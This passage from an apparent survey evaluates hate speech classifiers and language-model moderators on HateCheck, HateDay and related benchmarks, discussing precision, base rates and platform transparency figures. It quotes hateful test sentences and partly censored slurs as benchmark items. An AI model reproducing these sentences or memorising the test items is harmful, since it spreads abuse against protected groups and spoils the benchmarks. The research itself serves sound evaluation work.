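| Hate with slurs | 60 | 41 | 66 | 50 |
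| Neutral mentions of a protected group | 21 | 59 | 84 | 100 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| All hateful sentences | 76 | 66 | 90 | 9 |
| All harmless sentences | 36 | 49 | 48 | 87 |

A program that called every sentence hateful would have been right 69% of the time. Only Perspective did better, at 77%.

SiftNinja's high scores on harmless sentences are weak evidence that it can tell them from hateful ones, because it flagged very few sentences overall. It caught only 2 of the 140 hateful sentences that contained swearing. It also flagged a larger share of the harmless sentences (13%) than of the hateful ones (9%), mainly because it flagged slurs regardless of how people used them. More than half of its 156 false alarms were reclaimed slurs or innocent uses of words that can be slurs, as in "a queer feeling".

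The other three systems flagged most of the hate, so their results on swearing are more meaningful. They almost never mistook "F***ing hell, what a day" for hate. Most of their mistakes in telling the categories apart involved personal insults, attacks on non-protected groups and slurs. One would expect the opposite pattern from a filter that treats every swear word as hate.

The training labels probably help to explain the two BERT results. Davidson and colleagues' offensive tweets contain a lot of swearing, and here they all counted as non-hateful, so the model was trained on thousands of examples of non-hateful swearing. HateCheck's personal attacks, such as "You make me sick", often contain no swearing. A model trained on non-hateful insults that mostly contained swear words might misclassify insults without them as hateful.

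A classifier could also pass both swearing tests just by flagging group names, because the hateful sentences name a protected group and the harmless ones don't. The BERT model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets seems to have done something like this, since it flagged 79% of neutral sentences such as "I live with two Muslims". HateCheck has no test for friendly swearing about a group, which Perspective handled badly in Shen and colleagues' study.

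Results for reclaimed slurs varied widely by word, which the average does not show. The Davidson model accepted 17 of the 19 sentences with a reclaimed n-word and all 15 with "b*tch", but it flagged all 47 that contained "f*g", "f*ggot" or "q*eer". This is roughly what one would expect if labellers treated homophobic words as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive. Perspective flagged every reclaimed use of the n-word, "f*g" and "f*ggot", but accepted 73% of those with "b*tch".

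The same labelling habit probably explains why the Davidson model recognised attacks on women so poorly. It was tested on 421 sentences per group, identical except for the group named, and was right 35% of the time for women and between 69% and 74% for the other groups. Since 325 of the sentences about women are hateful, it missed at least 178 attacks, even if all its correct answers were on hateful sentences. The Founta model also did fairly badly on women (52%) and worse on disabled people (37%), while Perspective scored about 80% for every group.

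### Other languages

Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to ten languages in *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*, which contains 36,582 sentences that native speakers adapted from the English tests. They dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and innocent uses of slur words because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. They trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets and tested it in all ten languages.

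Swearing was the only harmless category in which the model did better than guessing in every language. Its accuracy there ranged from 57% in Hindi to 99% in Spanish. Accuracy was also lowest in Hindi and highest in Spanish for abuse of individuals (42% to 92%) and attacks on non-protected groups (26% to just over 70%).

The English pattern holds up, but the model wrongly flagged about four in ten harmless uses of profanity in Hindi and Arabic. It had no hate speech training data in either language, but it also had none in Dutch, German or Polish, where it scored above 90% on harmless swearing, so the lack of training data can't be the whole explanation. The model also tended to flag more text in Hindi and Arabic and less in Spanish and Polish. That tendency may partly explain its excellent Spanish score for harmless swearing, though it still caught about three quarters of the Spanish hate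 that contained swearing.

### More natural sentences

Template sentences are short and blunt, and they attack every group in the same way. To address this, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HATECHECK*, had GPT-3.5 write new examples for 24 of the 29 tests, leaving out those on altered spellings. They then used a second language model to remove sentences that did not fit their test, which reduced 5,874 candidates to 4,731.

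Jin and colleagues tested HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, on the sentences. It did worse on the new sentences than on the originals in 10 of the 13 tests of hateful sentences, by up to 30 percentage points. The hate it missed often contained no slurs or profanity. One example was "Women are nothing more than objects for men's pleasure", from a test of explicit dehumanisation that it had seemed to handle well. In the tests of harmless sentences, it did better on the new versions in seven and worse in three.

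HateBERT's training data may be part of the reason. The version tested was trained on OffensEval data, in which any text containing profanity counts as offensive. A detector of offensive language might well miss a politely worded attack on women, and its results are weaker evidence about classifiers trained to find hate.

The new sentences also have less reliable labels. Of the candidates in a sample of 951 that passed the automatic check, crowd workers gave 93% the intended label, and an expert judged that 89% fitted the intended test. GPT-3.5 was particularly bad at reclaimed slurs. One attempt, "I love being a proud trans individual!", contains no slur. Another sentence calls for all heterosexuals to be eradicated, but it is labelled non-hateful as an attack on a non-protected group, although HateCheck's definition covers sexual orientation. GPT-HateCheck is therefore useful for testing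 classifiers on hate without swear words, but the original is better for slurs.

### Commercial services in 2025

In *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), Willats, Pennington and colleagues ran three moderation systems on HateCheck in April and May 2025. They scored the results twice, first counting a sentence as flagged if the system detected any kind of harm, then only if it detected harm in one of its hate categories.

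| System | What counted as a flag | Hateful sentences missed (of 2,563) | Harmless sentences flagged (of 1,165) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Any harm | 0 | 413 |
| OpenAI moderation | Hate only | 0 | 23 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Any harm | 253 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Hate only | 494 | 31 |
| Perspective | Any harm | 218 | 521 |
| Perspective | Identity attack only | 482 | 249 |

For OpenAI's service, reading only the hate categories removed 94% of the false alarms without missing any hate. Some of the 413 false alarms were presumably correct detections of something else, such as a threat to an individual. But only 192 HateCheck sentences abuse individuals, objects or non-protected groups, so at least 221 of the false alarms must have come from other tests. Willats and colleagues don't give results for each test.

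Perspective's identity attack score has changed considerably since Röttger and colleagues tested it in December 2020. At the same threshold, false alarms fell from about 600 to 249, while missed hateful sentences rose from about 270 to 482. Accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%. The newer model may be better at telling hate from other text, or it may just give lower scores.

### Language models on the same tests

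*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested how well three small open language models classified the HateCheck sentences using various definitions of hate speech. The table shows the percentage correct, averaged over the definitions.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | 94 | 99 | 74 |
| Abuse of individuals (not hateful) | 38 | 66 | 56 |
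| Attacks on non-protected groups (not hateful) | 41 | 80 | 46 |
| Reclaimed slurs (not hateful) | 29 | 95 | 52 |
| Hate with slurs | 95 | 61 | 82 |

All three models again classified plain swearing more accurately than personal abuse. Llama and Mistral both distinguished hateful slurs from reclaimed ones poorly, but they made opposite errors. Llama caught nearly all the hateful uses but also flagged most of the reclaimed ones, while Mistral accepted nearly all the reclaimed uses but missed more than a third of the hateful ones.

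Melis and colleagues also tried adding an exception to the definition, under which attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions may be offensive but aren't hate speech. Mistral's error rate on harmless sentences that resemble hate fell from 35% with no definition to 23% with this one, but its error rate on hate with altered spellings rose from 21% to 29%. Llama did better on the harmless sentences with no definition than with this one.

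Larger and newer models do much better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports balanced accuracies between 0.953 and 0.966 for DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, tested in September 2026. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences, and guessing would give 0.50. By the same measure, Perspective scored 0.69 in 2020 and the BERT model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets scored 0.56.

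The models still mistake some personal insults for hate speech, though. All four got the same 26 sentences wrong, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or other non-protected targets, such as "You are human garbage", although such sentences make up only about 5% of HateCheck. The prompt asked whether each text was hateful without defining hate speech, so the models may have been using the everyday sense of "hateful", which can include vicious personal abuse. Wang and Song later added HateCheck's definition, but only for sentences that name a protected group, so their study doesn't show whether the definition would have corrected these errors.

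### Attacks on women mistaken for personal insults

Wang and Song also found that the old weakness in detecting attacks on women persists in a new form. Hy4 missed these attacks more often than identical attacks on the other six groups, by an average of 8.3 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM, while MiniMax showed no clear difference.

The models gave a short reason with each answer, and these reasons suggest that they often treated the attacks as personal insults. Hy4's reason for its answer on "I really can't stand women like you" was that the sentence expressed dislike of a specific individual, but it labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. For 22 of 30 sentences that Hy4 missed, its reason was that the attack was personal or not on a group, even though it correctly identified an attack on a group in another version of the sentence.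 A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but the labels still differ between versions of the same sentence.

Some of these answers are more defensible than Wang and Song suggest. "Woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, so "I really am just going to murder that woman" may be a threat to someone who happens to be female. Saying "that trans person" draws attention to the target's identity, much as an unnecessary mention of a landlord's religion does. The two sentences may therefore suggest different motives despite having the same form. This reasoning doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

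Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gap to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition also made Hy4 worse at recognising attacks on immigrants, because the model applied "national origin" more narrowly than HateCheck does.

### Southeast Asian languages

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the sentences to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. OpenAI's o3 did best, with F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.89. Across the models, counter-speech and negated hate were the hardest tests, while abuse of individuals and other non-protected targets was easier to classify than in English.

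Ng and colleagues also had a language model write longer, more colloquial sentences for the same tests. Models without extra training often failed to tell hateful swearing from harmless swearing in these sentences, so the good results on short template sentences may not carry over to longer, more informal text. Some of the errors may be due to flaws in the generated sentences, since only 72% of a checked sample met the researchers' quality standards.

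### What a pass is worth

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. A system that accepts all 100 of HateCheck's harmless sentences containing swear words may still fail on swear words, groups or combinations that HateCheck doesn't include. The researchers recommend also testing classifiers on real posts, where hate is far rarer than in HateCheck.

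A classifier can also learn to pass the tests without getting better at the task. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, trained BERT on part of HateCheck and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose sharply on the kinds of test it had seen, but when they withheld a whole class of tests, such as all those on slurs, training on the others didn't improve its accuracy on that class. It also got worse at classifying real tweets from the datasets of Davidson and colleagues and Founta and colleagues. After the extra training, the probability one model gave that a tweet calling two people "hipster f*ggots" was hateful fell from 98% to 0.2%.

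HateCheck's sentences have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 did. This possibility is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's perfect detection of hate in 2025, particularly because its moderation service had missed much of the implicit hate in Hartmann and colleagues' audit.

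## How well detectors do on an ordinary day's posts

About 69% of HateCheck's sentences are hateful. On a real platform the share is usually below 1%, so even a detector that seldom misjudges a harmless post can flag more harmless posts than hateful ones. To measure performance under these conditions, Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay from a random sample of all public tweets posted on 21 September 2022, without filtering by keyword.

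The 240,000 tweets form 12 samples of 20,000, eight for languages and four for countries where English dominates (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, or about 140 per sample. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones across the samples.

A single day may be unusual, since an election or a war can change whom people attack and how often. The gap between the rates of swearing and hate probably varies less. The 2014 study of cursing on Twitter found a swear word in about one tweet in thirteen, which is about 11 times HateDay's average share of hateful posts.

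### Why the scores fall so far

Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available detectors, mostly small language models that were popular in 2024. Average precision was 0.87 on HateCheck, 0.40 on academic datasets and 0.094 on HateDay.

Those three numbers are not directly comparable, because a random ranking would score roughly 0.7 on HateCheck and 0.007 on HateDay. The detectors were therefore only a little better than chance on HateCheck and about 13 times better than chance on HateDay. Much of the fall comes from the rarity of hate rather than from the detectors being worse at classifying real tweets. Moderators still have to work with the lower figure, because hate is rare on the platform too.

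*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 540,000 tweets from the same day. This audit followed Twitter's policy at the time, which covered only protected groups, whereas HateDay also counts attacks on political groups. The average share of hateful tweets fell to 0.29%. The narrower definition probably explains most of the difference, so changing the definition alone can more than halve a platform's measured hate rate.

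The table shows the best publicly available detector in each language, leaving out general-purpose language models. In all eight cases it was Perspective's identity attack score. The last column is average precision divided by the share of hateful tweets.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Average precision | Multiple of a random ranking (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.31 | 50 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.02 | 4 |
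| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 | 85 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.08 | 30 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.12 | 50 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 | 55 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.08 | 65 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 | 200 |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that detectors do worst in non-European languages. This holds for Turkish on both measures, but Indonesian looks much better once you account for its low rate of hate. English scores below French and Spanish partly because hate was rarer in the English tweets. Each row is based on only 32 to 181 hateful tweets, so the smaller differences mean little.

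### What the detectors ranked highest

On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each HateDay sample were offensive, or about 16 tweets. In several samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in the top 50. The average sample contained about 140 hateful tweets, so a perfect detector would usually have put only hateful tweets in the top 50.

In the 2026 audit, offensive tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5% by score. This is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so even with a perfect ranking, about 40% of the tweets in that top group would not have been hateful. Other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate without endorsing it, or were hard to judge because they lacked context or used unusual spelling.

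Political targets, which many definitions of hate leave out, can't be the main reason for the low scores. They were especially common in HateDay's German sample, but the 2026 audit excluded them and the best German score was still only 0.12.

The audit also tested a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was about a year old by late 2026. The model found most of the hate, but its precision was very low. Its instructions were to classify general profanity and merely offensive posts as non-hateful. They also described hate as often including "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, which may be broader than the rule the human labellers applied and could explain some of the false alarms.

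### A worked example

Suppose people write 100,000 posts in a day, of which 700 are hateful, 7,000 offensive and 92,300 neutral. A detector catches 61% of the hateful posts and flags 5% of the offensive ones, the rates Davidson and colleagues reported for their model in 2017. The table shows what happens if it also flags 2% of neutral posts, as their model did, or only 0.1%. These rates are illustrative, since nobody measured them on a random day's posts.

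| | Posts | Flagged, at 2% of neutral posts | Flagged, at 0.1% of neutral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful** | 700 | 427 | 427 |
| **Offensive** | 7,000 | 350 | 350 |
| **Neutral** | 92,300 | 1,846 | 92 |
| **All posts** | 100,000 | 2,623 | 869 |
| **Precision** | | 16% | 49% |

In the 2% version, about one in six flags is correct, compared with about 46% on Davidson and colleagues' own tweets, even though the error rates are the same.

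In general, if *h*, *o* and *n* are the shares of hateful, offensive and neutral posts, *R* is recall, and *F* is the false alarm rate for each harmless class:

precision = *Rh* / (*Rh* + *F*ₒ*o* + *F*ₙ*n*)

When *h* is small, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rates. To reach 90% precision with this recall, the detector could wrongly flag only 47 of the 99,300 harmless posts, or about one in 2,100. Eliminating every false alarm on neutral posts would raise precision only to 55%. The remaining false alarms would all be on offensive posts, so the detector could improve precision further only by better separating swearing and personal insults from hate.

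### Estimating how much hate a platform carries

Researchers and journalists often run a detector over a large set of posts and report the flagged share as the amount of hate. In the example, the true share is 0.7%. The detector with the 2% rate would give 2.6%, almost four times too high. The better one would give 0.87%, which is fairly close, but only because its 442 false alarms and the 273 hateful posts it missed partly cancel out.

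That luck may not last from month to month. The table below uses the better detector and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Posts flagged | Apparent rise in hate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 869 | |
| Hateful posts double to 1,400 | 1,296 | 49% |
| Offensive posts double to 14,000 | 1,212 | 39% |

If hate or rudeness doubled, the count of flagged posts would look almost the same in either case. A World Cup final could double rudeness alone, and a researcher relying on that count would report a surge in hate.

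The standard correction subtracts the overall false alarm rate from the share of posts flagged, then divides the result by recall minus the false alarm rate. With the original mix of posts, this recovers 0.7% exactly. But the overall false alarm rate depends on how many of the harmless posts are offensive. If offensive posts double and the researcher keeps using the old rate, the corrected estimate is 1.27%, a false rise of about 81%, compared with 39% before the correction.

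*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) advises against counting posts above a threshold or adding up scores as if they were probabilities. It recommends that researchers first use labelled posts to learn how a detector's scores relate to the truth, then state what they assume will stay the same when they apply the detector to new posts. In the example above, the assumption that the false alarm rate would stay constant was wrong.

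A classifier with good overall accuracy can still lead to false findings. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) gives the example of Perspective's toxicity classifier, which had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79. Researchers who used its labels would have found a small negative effect of likes on toxicity that did not exist.

Some detectors are much weaker than that. *Stronger Together* (2025) examined whether hate speech had increased on social media in New Zealand, using a model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets. The baseline model was 89% accurate, but its macro-averaged F1 was only 0.59. On those tweets, a program that labelled every hateful tweet as merely offensive and made no other mistakes would score about 0.65, so a score of 0.59 gives little assurance that a model can find hate at all, let alone track its growth.

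The safer method is to have people label a random sample, but hate is so rare that the sample must be large. The 2026 audit's 30,000 random English tweets contained only 58 hateful ones, so the margin of error is about a quarter of the estimate in either direction. Across eight languages, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets that day, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 202,000 to 250,000. The interval covers sampling error, but not differences between days or labelling mistakes.

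### How much human review would help

A detector can be too inaccurate to remove posts automatically and still be useful for deciding which posts moderators should read first. In the 2026 audit, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. If 290 of 100,000 tweets were hateful, moderators would have to read the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets to find about 145 of them, or one hateful tweet in every 22 they read.

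Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system that ranks tweets by hate score and early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes). Three moderators check each of the highest-ranked tweets, at 100 tweets an hour. With the staff that Twitter reported in 2023, the system would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages.

| Target across eight languages | Moderator positions | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
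|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 | 16.6% |

The first target is cheaper because the top 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the early engagement, while two thirds received none. Using one moderator per tweet instead of three would cut both costs by two thirds.

The simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they review and act before more people see it. The audit's trained labellers agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.50) when sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, so real moderators would miss some hate and remove some tweets that are merely rude.

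Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Their evidence supports the claim about spending better than it rules out technical limits. Arabic posts needed at least ten times as many moderators as German posts for similar results, partly because detectors were worse at ranking Arabic hate, so better detectors would make the same moderation cheaper.

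### What platforms' own figures show

Twitter's moderation of hate was also poor when the audit measured it from outside. Five months after they were posted, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including any their writers had deleted. Hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other comparable tweets, and that difference could be due to chance. For scams, the difference was about 29 points. Elon Musk bought Twitter during those five months, but Tonneau and colleagues think the result mostly reflects the earlier moderation team's work, because that team stayed in place for about the first month.

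Meta began publishing precision figures in late 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave averages of around 91% and 92% at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures are far higher than the precision in the worked example, but they cover all of Meta's policies together. Meta's page on hateful conduct lists prevalence, removals, appeals and restored posts, but not precision.

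An overall precision figure can hide many mistakes in hate removals. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the European Union in the first half of 2025. Spam accounted for 10.9 million and hateful conduct for 923,388, or 3.9%. If Meta's precision figure covered a similar mix, overall precision could be 96% even if every hate removal were wrong.

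The same report shows that Facebook relies less on automation for hate and insults than for most other violations. Software made 99% of the spam removals, 49% of those for hateful conduct and 15% of those for bullying and harassment. Meta doesn't explain the difference, but software may be worse at judging who is attacking whom, and why, than at recognising spam.

Precision also doesn't measure missed hate. Meta calculates it by checking samples of posts it has already acted on (*Precision*, 2025). The "proactive rate", the share of removed posts that the company found before anyone reported them, also leaves out missed posts. If Facebook found and removed ten hateful posts before anyone reported them but missed a million others, the rate would be 100%. Facebook (2021) acknowledged this limitation when its rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%.

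Facebook prefers to measure missed hate by prevalence, the share of content views that include a violation. *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views* (Culliford) reported that hate speech appeared in 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views when the company first published the figure in 2020. Prevalence is a sensible measure of exposure, but Facebook can lower it by showing hateful posts to fewer people without removing them. It also isn't comparable with HateDay's 0.7%, which counts posts regardless of how many people saw them.

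Meta's prevalence figures also depend on what its reviewers recognise as a violation. Meta attributed a rise in bullying and harassment on Facebook in 2025 largely to changes in reviewer training and procedures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that later reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. If the tools distinguish insults from hate differently than the reviewers do, the figures could change even though users' behaviour hasn't.

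The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026. Separate error rates for each policy, covering both wrongful removals and missed violations, would be the most useful figures for judging how well these systems tell hate from swearing.

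Users' complaints provide some evidence about missed hate. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews disputes under the Act, examined 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. Euronews (2026) reported that it disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. Users presumably dispute the decisions that seem most clearly wrong, so the platforms' overall error rate on reported posts is probably lower.

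## Language models that classify from a written definition

To change how a trained classifier separates insults from hate, developers usually have to label new texts and retrain it. With a general language model, they can rewrite the instructions instead. They give the model a policy in ordinary words, a text to classify and a list of allowed answers. If the model keeps labelling "Artists are parasites to our society" as hate, they can add a sentence to the policy that excludes occupations.

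The simplest version uses a language model with no training for moderation. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the prompt ends by asking for A (not hate) or B (hate), a short program can pick whichever letter has the higher probability. SemIf, one of the tools Paschalides and colleagues tested, works this way.

Some companies also train models specifically to follow policies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them where developers have too few labelled examples to train a good classifier, or where explainable labels matter more than speed. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models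 That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model's accuracy was only 46.3% on an internal test with several policies, slightly above GPT-5's 43.2%.

### Where moderation tools draw the line

OpenAI also runs a moderation service whose fixed categories separate insult from hate by target. "Harassment" covers harassing language "towards any target". "Hate" requires one of eight grounds: race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. Hateful content about any other group counts as harassment, and OpenAI gives chess players as an example.

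Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for checking what people and chatbots write to each other, has no harassment category among the 14 listed in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Its hate category covers content that is hateful towards people because of any of 11 protected characteristics, and also content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes", whoever the stereotypes are about. The closest category to personal insults is defamation, which covers only verifiably false claims about real, living people.

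Microsoft's *Harm categories*, as it stood in March 2025, has a broader category called "Hate and Fairness", which covers attacks based on attributes such as race and gender. Its list of attributes also includes "harassment and bullying", although these are behaviours. The table shows how a literal reader might apply the three sets of categories.

| Sentence | OpenAI | Llama Guard 4 | Microsoft |
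|---|---|---|---|
| "F*** this printer, it has jammed again." | None | None | None |
| "Dan, you are a useless a***hole." | Harassment | None | Hate and Fairness, as bullying |
| "Chess players are f***ing idiots." | Harassment | None, or Hate as a stereotype | Unclear |
| "Immigrants are thieves, all of them." | Hate, if nationality covers immigrants | Hate | Hate and Fairness |

None of the three has a category for profanity. That suits a platform that wants to allow the complaint about the printer, but a service for young children would need its own word list or rule. Perspective scores profanity, but it is about to close.

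A count of "hate" flags from Microsoft's service may include personal insults, whereas OpenAI's categories separate the two. Llama Guard's users can change how the model distinguishes them by rewriting the category descriptions in the prompt. They could also add a category for personal insults, though the model may apply it less reliably than the categories Meta trained it on.

### Ten questions in place of one

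A policy can also be broken into smaller questions. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, never ask the language model whether a text is hate speech. They ask these ten questions, shortened here:

1. Does the text target anyone for a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory towards anyone because of such a characteristic?
3. Does it use slurs or negative stereotypes?
4. Does it dehumanise a group or portray it as a threat?
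5. Does it blame a group for wrongdoing or social problems because of its identity?
6. Does it call for excluding a group or denying it equal rights?
7. Does it threaten a group or wish it harm?
8. Does it call on others to attack a group?
9. Is the speaker serious, as opposed to quoting, reporting or joking?
10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked because of that identity?

The program sends the model each question in a separate prompt, with a short explanation and some worked examples, so that one answer can't influence another. The model gives a brief reason and then answers yes or no. If it refuses or doesn't follow the format, the program uses whichever of the two words the model assigned the higher probability. For "Immigrants are thieves, all of them", the model should answer yes to questions 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 10, while "Dan, you are a useless a***hole" should get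 a yes to question 9 at most.

A decision tree then turns the ten answers into a label by checking one answer at a time, and each answer determines which one it checks next. Girón and colleagues fit the tree to a dataset's human labels, so it learns which combinations of answers those labellers treated as hate.

They tested eight open models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters on five datasets: Measuring Hate Speech (the MHS of Paschalides and colleagues), HateXplain, HateCheck, the small ETHOS set, and posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The checklist did better than a direct question about hate speech in 37 of 40 comparisons. For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, AUC on HateXplain rose from 0.63 with the direct question to 0.80 with the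 checklist.

This comparison gives the checklist an advantage. The direct prompt had no worked examples, while the checklist had explanations, examples and a decision tree fitted to thousands of human labels, though none came from the test dataset. The gain may come from any of these rather than from splitting the question.

Girón and colleagues also compared the checklist with fine-tuning, which trains the language model itself on the labels. The table shows the results for the same Mistral model. "Other" is the average over the four datasets the model wasn't trained on.

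| Training data | Fine-tuned, same dataset | Fine-tuned, other | Checklist, same dataset | Checklist, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| HateXplain | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Stormfront | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Mistral is one of the checklist's best cases. Fine-tuning did better than the checklist on unfamiliar datasets in 16 of 24 comparisons across all eight models and three training sets. The claim that the checklist is more robust is based largely on a relative score, which divides performance on other datasets by performance on the original one, so a method can do well on it by starting from a lower score.

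### What the decision tree learned about targets

Question 1 should separate personal insults from identity-targeted abuse, yet the trees hardly used it. They relied most on dehumanisation, threats, slurs, the speaker's seriousness and incitement. Girón and colleagues suggest that question 1 is redundant because a text that dehumanises or threatens a group must already have a target. But questions 4 and 7 refer only to "some group", which needn't be a protected one. "Artists are parasites to our society" could get a yes to question 4, and a tree that never checks question 1 would have no basis for distinguishing it from the same statement about immigrants.

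One of their examples is a comment that tells someone to "f***" a woman and calls that person a "loser piece of sh**". The tree labelled it non-hateful. Girón and colleagues describe the comment as a slur-filled insult to an individual that the dataset wrongly labels as hate, and they credit the checklist with keeping the two categories apart. But in their own table, the model found no slur and the dataset's label was also "not hate". The tree also reached its answer without checking question 1, and the result was close, since apparently about 52% of the training texts that ended at the same point were non-hateful.

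In another example, a post uses the "-a" form of the n-word and calls the people it refers to dirty. The checklist labelled it as hate, but the dataset's label was "not hate", which Girón and colleagues call a clear mistake. They may be right, but the post looks like African American English, and if its author is Black, he could be complaining about people he knows. The model treated the post as endorsing a racial insult, and the prompt contained nothing that could have indicated otherwise.

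### The same models under four definitions

Paschalides and colleagues tested more directly whether a written definition helps. Their four datasets have conflicting scopes. For example, MHS covers "innate characteristics" in general, while Dynamic leaves out attacks on men for being men. A model that applied one dataset's definition perfectly would therefore still make mistakes on the others.

They mainly studied "structured decision models", which choose from a list of answers and return a score for each instead of writing free text, and compared them with two commercial OpenAI language models. The table gives macro-averaged F1 for separating hate from everything else, with each dataset's definition in the prompt. Jev is a paid service, and Decider is a small open model.

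| | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck | Cost of 1,000 HateCheck texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.96 | $0.03 |
| Decider | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.73 | Run locally |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.97 | $0.12 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.98 | $1.18 |

GPT-6 Sol was nearly perfect on HateCheck but mediocre on MHS, where the much weaker Decider beat it by 12 points. HateCheck's sentences were written to have clear answers under its definition, while MHS consists of real comments, each judged by about three people. The difference between GPT-6 Sol's two results probably comes more from the texts and labels than from how well the model understood the definitions.

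DistilBERT, a small version of BERT trained on labelled examples, scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on the datasets it was trained on. But after training on MHS, it scored only 0.27 on HateCheck, worse than any of the decision models.

Jev came within 1.6 points of GPT-6 Sol on HateCheck at about 3% of the cost, and took 0.3 seconds per text instead of 1.4. A platform could also combine a cheap model with an expensive one. When Paschalides and colleagues sent GPT-6 Sol the 20% of HateXplain posts that a small local model was least confident about, F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.76.

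The commercial models' errors on HateXplain were mostly false alarms. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the posts labelled hateful, but only 49% of the posts it flagged had that label. It wrongly flagged about 580 of the 1,330 non-hateful posts. GPT-6 Sol caught 78% of the hateful posts, and 64% of the posts it flagged were labelled hateful, with about 260 false alarms.

Many of these posts were presumably ones that HateXplain's labellers had called offensive. In the three-way test described earlier, GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts hate and 14% normal, so it got fewer than half right. Laya, the best of the decision models on this task, labelled 46% hate and 32% normal. The main text gives a total of 548 offensive posts, but a table in the appendix gives only 285. If the table is correct, GPT-6 Sol wrongly labelled about 120 posts as hate, not 230.

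### What changed when the models received a definition

Paschalides and colleagues tested six decision models and CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies, on four datasets, with and without each dataset's definition. Adding the definition significantly raised agreement with the human labels in 8 of the 28 comparisons, significantly lowered it in 8, and produced no clear change in 12. CoPE's agreement fell significantly on three of the four datasets.

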